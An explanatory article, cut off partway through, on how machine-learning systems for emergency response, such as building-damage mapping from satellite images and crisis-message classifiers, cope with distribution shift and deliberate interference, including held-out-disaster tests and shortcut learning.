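# Robustness of machine learning in emergency response to distribution shift and deliberate disruption

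## What emergency systems learn and what can change before they are used

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Emergency services, hospitals and aid agencies use such software to map damaged buildings from the air, sort incoming calls and messages, forecast dangerous events and decide who gets help first. The examples come from past emergencies. The next emergency will differ from them in its place and severity, in the cameras that photograph it and in the words people use to describe it. Someone may also try to make the software fail. Robustness is, loosely, how well a system keeps working under these conditions.

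Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Because the 42% combines centres that depend on a system with centres that are only evaluating one, it is a better measure of interest than of reliance.

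### Four tasks

After an earthquake or a hurricane, responders want a map of the damaged buildings within hours. HASTE, a web platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, produces such maps from satellite and aerial images. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report in *HASTE* that the platform and its predecessors have served 31 disasters since early 2023. An analyst marks some damaged and some intact buildings on the new image, the platform fits a small model to those marks, and the model scores every other building in the scene. HASTE fits a new model each time because, according to Robinson and colleagues, the strongest models trained in advance on past disasters need matching images from before and after the event, and a disaster that resembles earlier ones. Responders usually have neither on the first day.

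The San Diego County sheriff's office gets 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day on its non-emergency line, and the operators who answer them also take 911 calls. Since March 2026, an AI system named Hyper has answered the non-emergency line first, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. It asks what the caller needs and transfers the call to, for example, the courts or the city police. Calls it cannot place join the queue for a 911 operator, and 911 calls still go straight to people. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reported that the system diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls in its first week. This figure measures workload, but not how many of those callers reached the right place.

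Google Flu Trends is an old but instructive case for forecasting. In 2008 researchers at Google noticed that searches about flu tracked the illness in a region, and they built the model to predict outbreaks. It was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and in 2015 Google quietly dropped it, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

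Two Swedish dispatch centres tested a system that ranks waiting patients by risk when there are more of them than free ambulances. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) calculate each patient's risk score from 2,367 variables, including age, answers to the nurse's questions and single words from the nurse's notes. In a randomised trial covering 1,245 such situations, dispatchers either saw which patient had the highest score or did not. They sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with this information and 62.5% without it, compared with 55.7% expected from random choice. The gain is uncertain because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed in their handling of missing data can change whether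 the result is statistically significant.

Even this much testing is rare in dispatch. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies since 2021, two of them randomised trials. Eleven developed a model and checked it on held-back data, but none of those eleven tested it on independent data, such as records from another institution or region.

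### What training promises

Write x for an input, say the image of a building, and y for the correct answer, damaged or intact. Training searches for the function f with the lowest average loss on n past cases,

(1/n) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, spell out the catch. The average is a sound estimate of the error on new cases if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and it offers no guidance if they do not. The distribution in question is the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with answer y. Any difference between p(x, y) in training and p(x, y) in use is a distribution shift. A shifted model may still do well. Its old test score just gives little reason to expect it.

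An average error rate also hides the conditions in which a model does badly. If a model errs on 5% of clear images and 40% of hazy ones, and 5% of the training images are hazy, its average error on them is just under 7%. On a coast where 60% of the images are hazy, the same model's error would be 26%. Viewing conditions do vary that much. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 building outlines in Robinson and colleagues' satellite images of Black River, and 17,000 of 61,000 in those of Montego Bay.

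### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies distribution shifts by whether the change is in p(y | x), the probability of an answer given the input, or in p(x | y), the probability of an input given the answer.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relationship between each input and its correct answer, p(y | x), stays the same. The hazy coast is one example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives another, a camera system trained on daylight images and then used at night for the first time. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes a case in Florida, where a damage model was used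 on drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. The images ranged in resolution from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres per pixel, and this variation made the model perform worse. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption where x causes y. In damage mapping, y causes x because the damage determines what the image shows, which is a reason to also consider the other factoring, p(y)p(x | y).

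Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y). The share of damaged buildings changes, but damaged buildings look the same. After Debby, a Category 1 storm, the drone model placed most of the 222 buildings it assessed in the lower damage classes. After Helene, a Category 4 storm, it placed the 193 buildings it assessed in higher classes.

Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. *dashi* (2026) illustrates this with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, whose definition moved from one set of criteria (SIRS) to another (SOFA). A patient with the same chart could count as septic before the change but not after it. For Covid-19, a dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs in 2020 but weaker ones by the end of 2022, because the virus had mutated. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, call this label shift, but it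 is closer to concept shift as defined here, because the symptoms of the disease changed and not only the number of people who had it.

Of the three, concept shift is the hardest to deal with. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no model can remain accurate under arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer, and that the remedy has to include further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples. Covariate shift and label shift are easier to handle in theory, but they seldom occur alone. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) notes the criticism that assuming only one of them is too simple for common tasks. In the Florida drone images, for example, both the severity of the storm and the image resolution varied.

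Shifts also differ in speed. A new disaster changes p(x, y) suddenly, whereas drift builds up in a system already in use. CSET attributes the drift in Google Flu Trends to changes in how people searched, some of which Google had caused by changing its product, though the company has released few details. Spangler and colleagues also expected drift, from new documentation habits and a different mix of callers, and had a committee monitor how well the risk score matched patients' later vital signs. They retrained the model once when the match seemed to be getting worse and again when the second dispatch centre joined, which was a sudden shift. With those two updates, they found no decline over nearly four years. Statistical tests can detect either kind of change once enough new data have arrived.

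### Deliberate interference

Input tampering means altering the data that a trained model receives to make it give a wrong answer. Freiesleben and Grote, for example, cite noise that is invisible to a person but makes a model classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that engineers use to train or update a model, so the fault is in place before the emergency starts. A system that operators retrain periodically, like the Swedish one, is exposed again at every update. HASTE trains during the response, so it depends on that day's labels.

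An attacker can flood a system with false reports without having access to the model or altering any genuine input. A classifier may correctly read a message as describing people trapped in a school when nobody is there. Better accuracy does not prevent this, because the report itself is false. Sometimes a single report is enough, if it comes from a trusted source. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. CSET puts the resulting fall in the Dow Jones index at $136 billion, reversed three minutes later, and suspects that algorithms caused it after rating the tweet as reliable. In *AI and Generative AI Transforming Disaster Management*, Raj, Shetgaonkar and colleagues (2025) warn that fabricated images that pass as real could similarly send disaster crews to the wrong place, though this is not a measured effect.

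Good results under ordinary variation, such as changes in weather, are poor evidence of how a model will perform under attack, because an attacker searches for weaknesses that ordinary variation exposes only by chance.

### Robust to what, and by which measure

Is HASTE robust? As it stands the question has no answer. Freiesleben and Grote's definition shows what is missing. They ask for a target (the thing that should stay stable), a modifier (the thing that changes), a domain (the range of changes under consideration) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, T is robust to M if

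d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures distance and do(M = m) means setting M to the value m by intervention. A testable claim about a damage mapper would then be that its recall drops by no more than five points when the storm changes, for any Atlantic hurricane that a satellite photographs through clear air. The tolerance depends on the job. Freiesleben and Grote allow much less slack to a model that supports clinical decisions than to one that catches emails from fraudulent publishers.

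The choice of target matters. Recall is the share of damaged buildings that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, misleads when one class is rare. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) points out that a model that always outputs "no damage" would score 75% on a standard image collection. Balanced accuracy averages the share of damaged buildings flagged and the share of intact buildings cleared, so the same model scores 0.5, which is chance. An outside evaluation of the Microsoft lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, cited by Robinson and colleagues, found that the map cleared 94% of undamaged health facilities and flagged 43% of damaged ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.69.

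Suppose a detector that flags 85% of damaged buildings and clears 85% of intact ones is used in two towns of 10,000 buildings each. In one town 35% of the buildings are damaged, and in the other 5% are. The 35% figure is realistic for training data. In the collection used in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026), 35.3% of image tiles contain at least one damaged building.

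| | 35% damaged | 5% damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 3,500 | 500 |
| Damaged and flagged | 2,975 | 425 |
| Intact but flagged | 975 | 1,425 |
| All alarms | 3,950 | 1,850 |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 75% | 23% |

This is pure label shift. If the target is recall or balanced accuracy, the detector is perfectly robust to it. If the target is precision, the detector falls apart, and precision is what a search crew notices, since more than three out of four addresses on its list now turn out to be intact. In general, with recall r, share of intact buildings cleared c and share of damaged buildings π,

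precision = rπ / [rπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)].

Counting alarms also overstates the damage in the lightly damaged town, where the detector flags 18.5% of the buildings, nearly four times the true share. HASTE's reports therefore estimate the number of damaged buildings from a checked sample and include a confidence interval.

The share of buildings damaged varies widely between disasters. Robinson and colleagues estimated that 62% of the larger buildings they could assess around Black River, Jamaica, were damaged. After the earthquakes of June 2026, HASTE flagged 12% of the buildings not hidden by cloud along the Venezuelan coast, though this figure counts alarms rather than confirmed damage. If these were the true shares, the detector in the example would have a precision of 90% in Jamaica and 44% in Venezuela.

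The model's predicted probabilities also need correcting. Suppose it was trained on data in which 35% of buildings were damaged, and it gives one building a 50% chance of being damaged, which is correct for that data. By Bayes' rule, the same image from a town where 5% of buildings are damaged should get a probability of about 9%.

### Why emergencies are hard for learned systems

CSET's rule of thumb is that machine learning does best in settings like web search, where fresh data keep arriving to update the model and no single decision carries high stakes. Disaster response usually meets neither condition.

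Images from before a disaster may be years old or missing, and the sensor, resolution and viewing angle change from one response to the next. Shibli and colleagues saw balanced accuracy fall from 0.807 to 0.638 on disasters absent from training. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) also reports a large drop in performance for every team in an international contest.

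Correct labels become available only after the decisions they could have informed. In the Swedish trial, the label was a score based on vital signs the crew took on reaching the patient, long after the dispatcher had chosen. For hospitals, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes such labels as costly and slow to obtain. HASTE's analysts avoid the delay by checking a sample of buildings against the imagery, but recall and precision then measure agreement with an expert's reading of the image. Both the expert and the model miss damage under an intact roof.

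The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. If missing a damaged building is 20 times as bad as a wasted visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of damage exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%. The building at 9% should then get a visit, even though it is probably undamaged. This ratio changes during an emergency. When crews are short, a wasted visit keeps them from reaching someone else, and training data from a quieter event does not show how much harm that causes.

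Finally, there is little time to retrain a model during an emergency. After the Maui wildfire of August 2023, images of Lahaina became available at 9 a.m. Pacific time, and Microsoft's lab delivered its assessment by 1 p.m. One round of labelling, training and review with HASTE's slower method takes one to two hours, so a schedule like that allows a few rounds at most. Small faults also take time to fix. In Florida, misalignment between the map data and the drone images cut the damage model's performance by at least 39.1%, and crews had to correct the alignment by hand, which delayed decisions.

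## Damage maps for disasters the model has not seen

A model trained on past disasters and used immediately on a new one would save responders hours of labelling and retraining. Many such models exist, and their published scores are often high, but a high score may come from testing the model on one part of a disaster after training it on other parts.

### From two images to a damage grade

The model receives two images of one place, taken before and after the disaster. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHT*, describe two designs. In the simpler one, a single network takes both images and labels every pixel as background, intact building, damaged building or destroyed building. The other design splits the work. One part finds the buildings in the earlier image, where they are still standing, and another part grades the damage at every pixel from both images. With X₁ and X₂ for the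 earlier and later image and M for each trained part,

location map = M_loc(X₁), grade map = M_grade(X₁, X₂), damage map = location map × grade map.

The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Background pixels have the value 0 in the location map, so any grade outside a building becomes 0.

Responders who already have building outlines need a model only to grade the damage. In *Quantum-Grassmann-Plücker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Farahkhah, Lagap and colleagues (2026) cut out one pair of images per building and stack each pair into a single input with six colour channels. A network pretrained on a large general image collection divides this input into 196 patches and turns each patch into 768 numbers. A small classifier, the only part trained on disaster images, then converts those numbers into one of four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage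 or destroyed.

Shibli and colleagues classify whole image tiles instead of single buildings. Their pretrained network turns the earlier image into a list of numbers z₁ and the later image into z₂. A linear classifier then uses z₁, z₂ and the difference z₂ − z₁ to predict whether the tile contains at least one damaged building. This is easier than grading each building, but the task has a loophole, described below.

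### The held-out-event test

Much of this research uses xBD, a collection of satellite images from 19 disasters made for a competition called xView2. According to Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025) in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, the organisers randomly assigned 80% of the tiles from ten disasters to training and 10% to each of two test sets. All tiles from the other nine disasters went into training. Every disaster in the test sets therefore also appears in the training data. A test tile may show the street next to one in a training tile, hit by the same storm and photographed by the same satellite.

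This arrangement rewards shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but not elsewhere. Suppose most tiles from one wildfire contain damage and few tiles from one flood do. A model that recognises the wildfire by its dry hills can label most of those tiles correctly without detecting burnt roofs, but dry hills may not indicate damage in the next disaster.

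A held-out-event test prevents a model from learning from the disaster it is tested on. Researchers train the model on all disasters but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each disaster. The disaster left out must not influence any step before testing, including the scaling of the inputs.

The random split is still useful for testing a model that will get some labels from the new disaster. Dietrich and colleagues point out that it resembles a response in which analysts label a small part of the affected area and the model maps the rest, which is roughly how HASTE works. It is the wrong test for a model that will get no such labels.

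### What a classifier could be using

In an October 2026 study at KTH in Stockholm, Shibli and colleagues ran both tests on the same images with four pretrained networks. Three of them, TerraMind, Prithvi-EO-2.0 and DOFA, are geospatial foundation models, large networks trained on satellite data so that others can reuse them where labels are scarce. The fourth, DINOv3, is a general image network. The images were 9,168 pairs from xView2's 19 disasters and 3,029 pairs from 11 of the disasters in BRIGHT, a newer collection that pairs an ordinary photograph from before each disaster with a radar image from after it.

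On xView2, the four networks' average balanced accuracy was 0.807 with the random split but only 0.638 when a whole disaster was held out. The drop on BRIGHT was larger, from 0.818 to 0.568. Since chance is 0.5, the classifiers lost 55% of their margin over chance on xView2 and 79% on BRIGHT.

Shibli and colleagues then removed or replaced information the classifier received, to find out what could support a prediction. The table gives balanced accuracy on held-out disasters.

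| What the classifier received | xView2 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Both images and their difference | 0.638 | 0.568 |
| Earlier image only | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Later image only | 0.617 | 0.553 |
| Number of buildings, no image | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| Metadata, no image | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| Both images, from mismatched places | 0.617 | 0.552 |

A predictor that used only metadata (hazard type, sensor, data source and pixel size) and no images reached a balanced accuracy of 0.725 on xView2 and 0.600 on BRIGHT under a random split. On held-out disasters it had no predictive value. A simpler predictor scored each test tile by the share of its disaster's training tiles that were damaged. It ranked a damaged tile above an undamaged one 82.1% of the time on xView2 and 71.5% on BRIGHT, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore score well above chance on a random split just by identifying which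 disaster a tile comes from.

Networks given only the image from before the disaster, which cannot show damage, still beat chance on unseen disasters. On BRIGHT, they did as well on average as networks that also had the radar image from after the disaster. This is partly a limitation of the set-up. Shibli and colleagues copied the single radar channel three times to fit networks that expect colour images, and they present the result as a compatibility test, not as the best that radar can do. But the same set-up scored 0.818 on the random split, which is hard to explain if the networks could barely use the radar, unless much of that score came from recognising the scene.

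The building count is the loophole. A tile counts as damaged if any building in it is damaged, so a tile with more buildings has more chances. If each building has probability p of being damaged, independently of the others, then a tile with n buildings contains at least one damaged building with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, this chance is 5% for a tile with one house, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Real damage is clustered, which weakens the relationship, but on BRIGHT the building count alone still scored well above the image features (0.653 against 0.568). This is little use to a crew, because the count helps predict which tiles contain a damaged building but not which buildings in a tile are damaged. Results for tiles, good or bad, are therefore only a loose guide to results for maps of single buildings.

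For the last control, Shibli and colleagues tested the classifiers on earlier and later images from different places, drawing the substitute from the same disaster and from tiles with the same label. Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.021 on xView2 and 0.016 on BRIGHT, so the classifiers relied little on comparing the same place before and after. They may still have been detecting real damage, because the substitute for an image of a damaged tile also shows damage, and a collapsed roof is good evidence even without the matching earlier image.

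Shibli and colleagues note that their controls identify cues that predict damage, but the image classifier may not use those cues. Some context is also legitimate evidence, since a dense district in a storm's path probably does contain a damaged building. The drop in performance on held-out disasters was measured directly. Shortcut learning is a plausible explanation for it, but a model that has learned what damage looks like can also fail on a new disaster.

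Giving each combination of disaster and label equal weight in training barely changed balanced accuracy (0.638 on xView2 and 0.570 on BRIGHT), so the dominance of large disasters was not the main problem. Compressing the features helped more. Each tile has between 9,216 and 12,288 features, and reducing them to 256 with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, raised balanced accuracy to 0.654 on xView2 and 0.594 on BRIGHT. A small neural network trained on the damage labels reached 0.658 and 0.582. Supervised contrastive learning, which moves tiles with the same damage label closer together and tiles with different labels further apart, reached 0.664 and 0.588.

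The best method on each collection gained 0.026, which recovers 15% of the loss on xView2 and 10% on BRIGHT. Shibli and colleagues also tried a contrastive variant that drew tiles together only if they came from different disasters, which should have discouraged the network from sorting tiles by event. It scored slightly lower than the ordinary version, at 0.661 on xView2 and 0.585 on BRIGHT, which suggests that recognising the event is not the whole problem.

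### Networks trained on damage throughout

The KTH classifiers used pretrained networks that stayed fixed. A network trained end to end for damage mapping might transfer better. Chen and colleagues tested seven such networks on all 14 disasters in the BRIGHT collection. They measured performance by mean intersection over union. For each class, they divided the area that both the prediction and the truth assign to the class by the area that either assigns to it. They then averaged the results over the four classes, which are background, intact, damaged and destroyed.

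When tiles from every disaster appeared in training, the seven networks averaged between 47.7% and 52.3% across the disasters. When each disaster was held out of training in turn, they averaged between 34.1% and 39.4%. ChangeMamba, the best network on new disasters, fell from 51.4% to 39.4%. Adding one labelled image pair from the new disaster for training and another for validation raised its average to 43.2%, which is some support for labelling a few images on the day of a disaster.

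These percentages are more alarming than they look, because two of the four classes are background and intact buildings. A network that outlined buildings well but labeled all of them intact would score about 42%, a rough estimate based on the average share of damage in BRIGHT and ChangeMamba's accuracy at finding buildings. That score would be lower in a new place, where buildings are harder to find. Even so, an average in the high thirties is compatible with very little skill at grading damage.

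The averages also combine very different results. When each eruption was held out of training, ChangeMamba scored 60.4% on the 2021 eruption at Goma in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 34.2% on the one at La Palma in Spain later that year. It had scored over 62% on both with the ordinary split. Having another volcano in the training data evidently did not ensure a good score on the one held out.

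Chen and colleagues tested six methods that need no labels and look for change between the two images instead of learning from past disasters. These methods had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between 68% and 85% on the older test images for which researchers had designed them. On BRIGHT they scored between 11% and 16%, and random guessing scored 8%. One reason is that vegetation, water levels and new construction also change between two images. Chen and colleagues also blame earlier testing practice, in which researchers tuned a method on the same images they used to evaluate it.

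### Coarser images and simpler models

Sharp satellite images like those in xBD are not always available after a disaster, so Dietrich and colleagues asked whether free images from Europe's Copernicus satellites could complement them. Each pixel in these Sentinel images covers about 10 metres, against half a metre in xBD. They matched 10,315 xBD image pairs from 16 disasters with Sentinel photographs and radar, and merged all grades of damage into one. They then trained several models twice, once on the competition's random split and once on a split by event that held out five disasters.

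| F1 score | Random split | Event-based split |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMamba, overall | 0.800 | 0.655 |
| ChangeMamba, finding buildings | 0.651 | 0.362 |
| ChangeMamba, grading damage | 0.863 | 0.780 |
| Two-step U-Net, overall | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| Two-step U-Net, finding buildings | 0.597 | 0.502 |
| Two-step U-Net, grading damage | 0.831 | 0.799 |

ChangeMamba was the best model on the random split, but a plain U-Net, an older and simpler network, did better on unseen disasters. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that ChangeMamba had memorised features of particular events or places, while the smaller U-Net lacked the capacity to memorise as many.

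The overall score weights damage grading at 70% and finding buildings at 30%, and most of the points ChangeMamba lost were for finding buildings. Dietrich and colleagues note that responders can often get building outlines from a national inventory or a global map. For grading alone, the gap between the two models on unseen disasters is only 0.019. The simpler model's advantage may also be limited to coarse images, since ChangeMamba was the best network on unseen disasters too when tested on BRIGHT's sharp images. But both studies find that models tend to transfer better when they find buildings and grade damage separately rather than at once.

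The two columns come from different sets of disasters, so comparisons across a row are less reliable than comparisons down a column. For example, the U-Net did better on the Guatemala volcano when that disaster was held out (0.721) than when it was not (0.611), because the random split happened to test only five tiles, all difficult.

Replacing the U-Net with a pretrained geospatial model did not prevent the drop in overall score on unseen disasters. The score fell from 0.764 to 0.634 with Prithvi and from 0.723 to 0.533 with DOFA. Dietrich and colleagues kept these networks fixed and trained only the last stage, so retraining them fully might give better results.

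The type of hazard made a larger difference than the choice of model. A U-Net trained only on California's Woolsey wildfire graded damage from the Santa Rosa wildfire with an F1 of 0.868, while one trained only on Hurricane Michael scored 0.055 on Hurricane Matthew. Burnt areas are large and change colour in much the same way each time, whereas hurricane damage is more localised. For the Mexico earthquake, the damage score was zero even with training tiles from the same disaster. The damaged buildings were small and scattered, and human interpreters could not see the damage at 10-metre resolution either, so better transfer would not have helped.

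### One tornado to the next

In a milder test, Farahkhah and colleagues trained five classifiers on the tornadoes that struck Joplin and Moore and tested them on a third, in Tuscaloosa. The hazard, country and image collection were the same, and the classifiers were given the building outlines. The simplest classifier correctly recognised 84.5% of undamaged buildings in the Joplin and Moore test images. In Tuscaloosa it recognised 56.7% of undamaged buildings and labelled another 33.5% of them as having minor damage.

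Label shift is an unlikely explanation because it leaves recall unchanged, and the share of buildings with some damage was almost the same in both test sets (24% and 25%). The images of undamaged buildings in Tuscaloosa must have differed in ways that affected the classifier, possibly because of debris, dust and shadow around the buildings. Farahkhah and colleagues show a few images that all five classifiers got wrong and point to these features in some of them, but the examples don't indicate how common the problem was.

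The best of the five on undamaged buildings also fell, from 89.2% to 68.3%. All five used the same fixed network and random seed, and Tuscaloosa is a single tornado, so their ranking could easily change elsewhere. The drop across all five is firmer evidence than their ranking.

Satellite mapping in general has the same problem. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks, with changes in time period, place, scale, sensor and data source. The models performed around 20% worse on shifted data, whatever their size, design or training method. They were about as robust as general image networks, and no more robust than models trained from labels alone. The 20% figure covers many tasks besides damage mapping, so it is a poor guide to how much worse a particular damage map will be.

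### Choosing a model without labels from the new disaster

During training, engineers save several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for this purpose. A new disaster has no labelled examples, so the validation data must come from old disasters.

Chen and colleagues compared the performance of the version chosen in this way with that of the version that did best on the new disaster. For most networks the gap was substantial. Choosing with the help of one labelled image pair from the new disaster narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the gap is luck, because picking the best of many versions after seeing their results favours those that did well by chance, which no rule could predict. But the gap would be smaller if the rule were a good predictor of performance on the new disaster.

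Validation scores can also mislead engineers about design choices. When Dietrich and colleagues gave their building finder the later image as well as the earlier one, its validation score on the event-based split rose only from 0.869 to 0.891, but its score on the unseen test disasters rose from 0.566 to 0.722. An engineer who saw only the validation score could reasonably have left the later image out.

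In the tornado study, the classifier with the highest validation score came third of five on Tuscaloosa by macro-F1, the average F1 over the four grades. The one with the lowest validation score came second, 0.2 points behind the best classifier. These differences are small enough to be noise, which is a reason not to choose a classifier by them. Doerksen and Kerner similarly found that none of their top three fully retrained models came first in more than two of the five types of shift.

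### Why the same damage looks different

A new disaster brings a different town, a different hazard and often a different sensor, so a lower score does not show which change caused the drop. *RSPDBench* (2026) raises this objection to EarthShift and similar tests. *REOBench* (2025) instead applies twelve kinds of controlled disturbance to sharp optical images. It finds noticeable losses in performance, but it leaves out radar and the comparison of images over time, which are central to damage mapping.

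Radar satellites send out microwaves at a slant and record the strength of the echo. They work at night and through cloud or smoke, but the slanted view distorts shapes and lets one object hide another. Chen and colleagues compared the echoes from intact, damaged and destroyed buildings in different disasters. Even between disasters of the same type, such as two earthquakes, the echoes from damaged and destroyed buildings differed markedly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layout of the town, the building materials and the angle of the radar beam may explain this, but they do not separate the effects. If echoes typical of destroyed buildings in one town are typical of damaged buildings in another, this is concept shift, in the terms used earlier, and a boundary learned in the first town will be wrong in the second.

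The differences between hazards are greater, because burnt, flooded and collapsed houses have little in common physically. On the ordinary split, the overlap between predicted and true destroyed areas, averaged over Chen and colleagues' seven networks, was above 70% for wildfires and volcanoes. For buildings that were damaged but not destroyed, it was below 20% in wildfires and around 5% in eruptions. The overlap for damaged buildings was much higher in floods and hurricanes, at roughly 50% and 60% respectively. Chen and colleagues think the radar was picking up water and disrupted ground around the buildings, a cue that would be useful in a flood but not in an earthquake.

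The networks' scores fall more on new disasters than they do when radar replaces photographs. For five disasters, Chen and colleagues also had clear photographs from after the event. One network, DamageFormer, scored 65.6% with radar, 69.8% with photographs and 70.8% with both. Its score was thus about four points lower with radar than with photographs, while the networks typically lost ten to fifteen points on new disasters, though these two comparisons use different sets of disasters.

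The damage grades also change meaning from one disaster to another. In BRIGHT, "damaged" covers a house with a partly collapsed roof, a partly burnt house, and a house surrounded by water. The original labels came from three agencies with different scales. Chen and colleagues mapped them onto one scale, checked each building again, and changed "possibly damaged" to intact where they could see no clear structural damage. This makes the labels more consistent but builds a cautious definition of damage into every model trained on them. Dietrich and colleagues consider the lines between xBD's four grades ambiguous and dependent on the type of disaster, which is one reason they merged the damaged grades. Some of the error on a new disaster therefore comes from disagreement about what the grades mean, which a better network would not remove.

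### Which errors matter to responders

Most mistakes in Tuscaloosa were between neighbouring damage grades. Farahkhah and colleagues point out that confusing major damage with destruction is less serious than confusing it with no damage, although the training loss penalises both equally. The simplest classifier's results look rather different when grades are merged by how a crew would respond to them.

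| Simplest classifier | Joplin and Moore | Tuscaloosa |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings flagged at any grade | 91% | 90% |
| Flagged buildings that are damaged | 65% | 41% |
| Badly damaged buildings flagged as such | 92% | 84% |
| Buildings flagged as badly damaged that are | 74% | 47% |

The classifier missed hardly any more damaged buildings in Tuscaloosa than before, counting every grade of damage. But it lost precision, which matters most when crews are short. More than half of the addresses on its list of badly damaged buildings (those with major damage or destroyed) would be wrong. Counting flagged buildings would again overstate the damage, since the classifier flagged 1,039 as damaged and 480 were.

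Rare errors can also matter if they come from a large class. The classifier labelled only 3.3% of Tuscaloosa's undamaged buildings as destroyed, but there were so many undamaged buildings that 46 of the 162 it labelled destroyed were actually undamaged.

Some errors lower a model's score without affecting the emergency response. A crew with an address, for example, does not need the map to show exactly where the roof ends. Dietrich and colleagues trained their models to draw building outlines too large so as not to miss damage. When they ignored a three-pixel margin around each building in scoring, the U-Net's score for finding buildings on the random split rose from 0.597 to 0.891.

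Missed collapses are the most worrying errors, especially when they occur together. A crew will probably find a single missed house on a street where the model flagged the others, but may never be sent to a street the model missed entirely. Chen and colleagues show such failures after the 2021 explosions in Bata, Equatorial Guinea, where the networks labelled severely destroyed buildings as intact, and after the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan, where they largely missed widespread collapses. In both cases the training data included other tiles from the same disaster.

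## Messages, calls and radio traffic in a new emergency

When a damage map misses a street, people there may still phone for help or post online. Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* that a large disaster can produce up to millions of posts a day, many of them chatter. Classifiers sort these posts, and speech recognition turns calls and radio traffic into text that software can sort the same way.

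### From a post to a category

Much of the research uses HumAID, a collection of about 77,000 English tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. Paid workers sorted the tweets into ten categories, including urgent needs, injured or dead people, infrastructure damage, sympathy, and posts with no humanitarian content.

Engineers commonly automate the job in one of two ways. One is to train a small language model such as BERT on labelled posts from past disasters. BERT turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words, and a final layer converts these lists into a score for each category. The other is to give a large language model (LLM) the definitions of the categories and ask it to pick one. This needs no labelled posts, which is attractive on the first day of an emergency.

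A new disaster brings new place names and hashtags. Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, give the example of #JakartaFlood. If many training posts with this hashtag ask for help, a model can learn to treat the hashtag itself as a sign of a request for help, which is no use in the next flood. Imran and colleagues found that hazard terms can also mislead, with phrases like "category 5 hurricane" leading one LLM, Mistral 7B, to label warnings as reports of damage.

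The mix of posts also changes, which is called label shift. By Seeberger and colleagues' counts, tweets with no humanitarian content made up 4.8% of their HumAID training data and 10.1% of the tweets from the disasters they used for testing. All of these posts come from Twitter, so the tests give little idea of how well a classifier would work on a platform where people write longer messages or don't use hashtags.

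### Tests on later disasters

Researchers have tested whether classifiers transfer between crises for at least a decade. *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages* (2016) trained classifiers on some crises and tested them on a fixed part of another, either of the same type or a different one (for instance, training on earthquakes and testing on floods). Such studies were hard to compare because each collection had its own categories. CrisisBench merged eight collections under one set of labels, but *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) points out that the merger lost some distinctions and left out records that did not fit.

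HumAID avoided that problem by labelling everything afresh. Early transformer models, the family that includes BERT, reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.75 on HumAID, according to *HUMAID-NER* (2026). But its standard test set includes tweets from all 19 disasters, so it does not test models on disasters absent from the training data.

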